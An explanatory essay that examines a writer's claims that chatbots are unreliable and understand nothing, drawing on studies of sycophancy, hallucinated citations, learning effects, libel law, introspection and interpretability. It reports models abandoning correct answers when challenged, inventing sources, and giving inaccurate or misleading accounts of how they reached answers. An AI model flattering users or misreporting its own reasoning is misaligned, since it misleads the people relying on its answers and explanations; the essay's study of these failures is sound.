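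The models changed their answers when challenged in 58% of cases. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15%. Simple objections led to the most corrections, while rebuttals with citations led to the most new errors.

Stevens's simple question about the Founding Era changed the answer for the better, the more common result in this experiment. But because of the 15%, a user who does not already know the answer cannot treat an apology as confirmation. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. One likely cause of the problem is that developers train chatbots on people's ratings of sample answers, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

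Challenging a chatbot can also lead it to replace one false claim with another. When Lin asked about a 2018 article from which ChatGPT had quoted him, it apologized and withdrew the citation. In the same reply, it offered a 2017 article that also did not exist, giving a co-author, journal, volume and page numbers.

### The warning to students

Stevens addressed his Copilot article to parents and teachers. In Mind Matters, he advised students to ask chatbots for their sources and to read those sources, and he suggested that teachers require support from sources other than AI. Reading the sources is the important step. Lin asked for sources and got fictitious ones, so a student who asks but does not look them up may become more confident in a false claim.

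Many young people do seem inclined to trust the answers. BBC research that the EBU cites found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. Expertise only partly protects people from being misled. Lin found the invented testimony so plausible that he briefly wondered whether he had given it.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues measured how chatbots affect learning, which surveys and anecdotes do not show. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, or no AI. The plain chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but its users still scored 48% better in practice than students without AI. On a later exam without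 the chatbot, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. The version with hints largely avoided this loss.

The experiment supports Stevens's concern, but for a somewhat different reason. The researchers explain that students relied on the plain chatbot for solutions instead of working them out. A chatbot that made no mistakes could do the same damage. GPT-4 is also far weaker at mathematics than current models, so students today would see fewer such errors and might have even less reason to work the problems out themselves.

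## Do the tests show that chatbots understand nothing?

Stevens's warning that chatbots make mistakes is well supported, but he also believes that a chatbot has no idea what it is printing. He made that argument most fully in Mind Matters, when he asked whether Jonathan Turley could sue ChatGPT for libel. It runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT describes itself as a program that generates human-like text. It does not claim to tell the truth or to know anything.
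2. It manipulates text without being conscious of what the sentences mean or whom they might hurt.
3. It therefore does not know what its own sentences mean, "let alone whether they are true."
4. So it cannot publish a falsehood either knowingly or recklessly, which a public figure must prove in a libel case.

The first premise gives the conclusion little support, because something can have knowledge without claiming it. The argument depends on the second premise, which Stevens asserts in this article without arguing for it.

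The argument also runs together three claims about chatbots:

- their answers are unreliable;
- they do not grasp the meaning of what they print; and
- they are not conscious, meaning that they have no experiences or feelings.

A chatbot's unreliability does not imply that it fails to grasp meaning or that it lacks consciousness. A printed encyclopedia is reliable but grasps nothing, and a person who is badly confused about history is still conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could grasp meaning without being conscious.

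### Does the libel question depend on what ChatGPT knows?

The legal conclusion does not depend on whether chatbots understand anything. In *The Defamation Machine*, Grimmelmann (2024) separates the question of whether an AI can produce meaning from the question of whether it can have knowledge, and adds that lawyers do not have to accept philosophers' answers to either. The law already treats corporations as persons that can commit defamation, and he argues that it could treat computers the same way.

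An American court has since decided a case of this kind by considering the company's liability. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT gave a journalist a fabricated allegation about him, and he lost in May 2025. According to Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, the court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, even under the ordinary negligence standard. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, adds that Walters had admitted he suffered no damage. Stevens had predicted that victims would have little recourse, and Walters had none, but for reasons unrelated to whether ChatGPT has a mind.

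### Stevens's later articles

Stevens gave reasons for his second premise in Mind Matters' *Brain Surgeon Shows Why AI Can Never Become Human* (2025). Drawing on a book by Robert Marks, he wrote that AI can only follow step-by-step instructions and lacks creativity, understanding and sentience. He also cited *The Immortal Mind*, in which the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor and the writer Denyse O'Leary argue that the mind is more than the brain. They say, for example, that some people born without large parts of the brain are conscious, and that surgeons who stimulate the brain with electrodes can evoke memories and emotions but never abstract reasoning. Stevens concluded that a machine built to mimic a brain would still not have a mind.

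This evidence has other possible explanations, such as the brain's ability to reorganize itself. Even if Stevens is right about human minds, that would not show that a machine cannot work out what a sentence means. His comparison also relies on a doubtful picture of AI. He writes that an AI system's functions are "all identifiable in specific hardware and software," but Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

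In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), Stevens objected that the word "denialist" smears thoughtful critics. He accepted that the word would fit someone who said language models are fake or AI systems never improve. He did not discuss understanding in the article, but it commits him to taking evidence of improvement seriously.

### Can a chatbot report on its own workings?

A chatbot can describe itself correctly without examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" only because its developers trained it to. ChatGPT's introduction of itself to Stevens may well have come from the same kind of training.

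A chatbot can also answer correctly but wrongly describe how it got the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it.

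Lindsey then looked for cases in which a model's report does depend on its internal state. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept such as "all capitals" produced in a model, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may invent other details in their replies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes later experiments on other models, which often detected something unusual but made up what it was.

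Other evidence is mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) tested 21 open-source models and found no sign that they had special access to their own knowledge of grammar. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable result with 18 newer models. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted what the first would decide in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in the predictors' accuracy. A rise from 70% to 76%, for example, would be 20% of the possible improvement, or 6 of the 30 points available. A model's own explanations also helped more than ones that other models wrote for it, which suggests some self-knowledge.

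But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

### Copilot's account of its mistake

Copilot attributed its mistake about the Fugitive Slave Act to "conflating two distinct historical periods" while trying to illustrate resistance to unjust laws. Stevens seems to have accepted this explanation, since he wrote in Mind Matters that the mistake was "algorithmic more than factual." The first part only redescribes the error, and anyone who compared the answer with the date could have written it. The second part, about what Copilot was trying to do, is a claim about what happened inside the model, and nothing in the conversation supports it.

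Copilot might have had some access to the cause. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread," into a model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When they also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intended. So a model's account of an earlier answer can depend on its internal state at the time, though the second account was wrong. Stevens could have run a simpler test by giving Copilot a mistaken answer that another chatbot had written, presenting it as Copilot's own, and asking what went wrong. An equally confident explanation would have shown that such explanations are weak evidence of what caused a mistake.

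A chatbot can also admit its mistakes fluently and still have poor judgment. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then told them the correct matches and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. Copilot was similarly polite in its exchange with Stevens. Yet when the models had no information about where the texts came from, DeepSeek was the least accurate and the most confident of the six. This is a small case study, with only three texts.

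### Using a chatbot as a witness

Stevens often relies on what chatbots say about themselves. He quoted ChatGPT's self-description to show that it knows nothing, and he wrote that Copilot "admitted" it does not put accuracy first. If chatbots do not know what their sentences mean, it is hard to see how they can admit anything.

The best defense of Stevens is that he does not need to believe the chatbots' statements to use them as evidence. A lawyer can quote a witness's contradictory statements to show that the witness is unreliable, without accepting any of them as true. Stevens can also argue that anyone who trusts Copilot should believe its warning that its answers can sound authoritative and still be wrong, and that anyone who does not trust it does not need the warning.

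This argument works well for the claim that chatbots are unreliable, but not for the claim that they understand nothing, because someone who trusts ChatGPT's description of itself will also believe the part about understanding language. It also doesn't apply to a figure that Stevens repeated in Mind Matters' *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?* (2025). Robby Starbuck, an influencer who is suing Google for defamation, says in his complaint that Google's AI "admits" it delivered false information about him to approximately 2,843,917 users. That number matters only if it is true, and it may itself be a hallucination, since a chatbot would not normally have access to such a count.

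### The case that chatbots grasp nothing

The best-known argument for Stevens's view comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which are excellent answers. The people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man does not understand a word. Searle argues that a computer is in the same position, because it handles symbols by their form, without access to their meaning.

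If Searle is right, a chatbot that never made a mistake would understand no more than one that invents court cases, so Stevens's examples of errors would add nothing to the argument. Although Searle's argument supports Stevens's conclusion, the two disagree about the mind. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle concludes that "only a machine could think," because he regards brains as machines of a very special kind. Stevens believes that the mind goes beyond the brain.

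Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and still understand nothing. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* objects that today's language models do connect words with meaning, though it grants that the programs of 1980 arguably did not. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings end up with similar lists. Searle could say that similarities between lists are still only relations between symbols.

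*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues more recently that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. The second premise is more disputed. The paper also accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a chatbot's output, so Copilot could be useful to an editor even if it meant nothing by its answers.

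Experiments give Stevens more direct support. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways, so a short set of well-chosen questions can reveal any misunderstanding. A model might misunderstand the concept in ways no person would, and so pass the exam without understanding it. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding," after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that they did not rhyme.

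They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed on 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example and 40% of those that asked it to edit one. It also misjudged about 28% of the examples it had to classify, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper doubles this last figure, so that a score of 1 means guessing.)

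This is good evidence that the models understood meaning inconsistently, but not that they understood nothing, since they did much better than chance. The researchers used examples to argue that people would not fail in these ways, but did not give people the same tasks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. In a separate test of whether models agreed with their own earlier answers, GPT-4o scored 0.64 but the newer o3-mini scored 0.03, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing.

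### The case that they grasp something

The strongest evidence against Stevens comes from studies of the models' internal workings. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found that it first activated a representation of Texas, then used it to reach Austin. When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A model that had only memorized the sentence would not behave like this. Claude also used some of the same representations to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, which suggests that it was working with a concept and not only with words.

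The same research complicates Stevens's statement that chatbots "know only text and numbers." By default, Claude declined to answer questions about people, but a signal that it recognized the name switched off this default. The signal sometimes fired for a name that the model recognized but had no other information about, and Claude then made up an answer. So the model had some information about the limits of its knowledge, although it used that information badly. Anthropic was studying its own product, and its method captures only a fraction of the calculation even for a short prompt. But the researchers changed the model's internal state and observed the effect, so their findings do not rely on Claude's descriptions of itself.

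Mathematics provides a different kind of evidence. In October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. A proof that only sounded right would fail this check, and the model could not have copied the proof because nobody had written one before.

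Searle could point out that proofs are symbol manipulation and that the program checking them understands nothing. That is true of checking a proof, but finding one means choosing a useful path among an enormous number of valid steps, and we would call that understanding in a person. The result is also hard to reconcile with Stevens's claim that AI lacks creativity. It is much weaker evidence about whether a chatbot can get the date of a statute right.

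Stevens's own sessions provide little evidence for or against understanding. People who understand a subject still make mistakes about it. Stevens did not know about the Fugitive Slave Act of 1793, but he clearly understood what such a law was. An error counts against understanding only if it is the kind that someone with the concept would not make, as with GPT-4o's rhymes. Putting a famous law in the wrong period is not that kind of error, since many students do it.

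None of these experiments shows whether chatbots are conscious. A model could use a representation of Texas without experiencing anything, and there is no agreed test for experience in a machine. Asking the chatbot does not help, because developers influence the answer. *Claude and performative uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes training models to profess uncertainty about whether they are conscious. It cites an experiment in which Meta's Llama, when it was least deceptive, claimed to have subjective experiences. Stevens would presumably, and rightly, not accept that claim as testimony.
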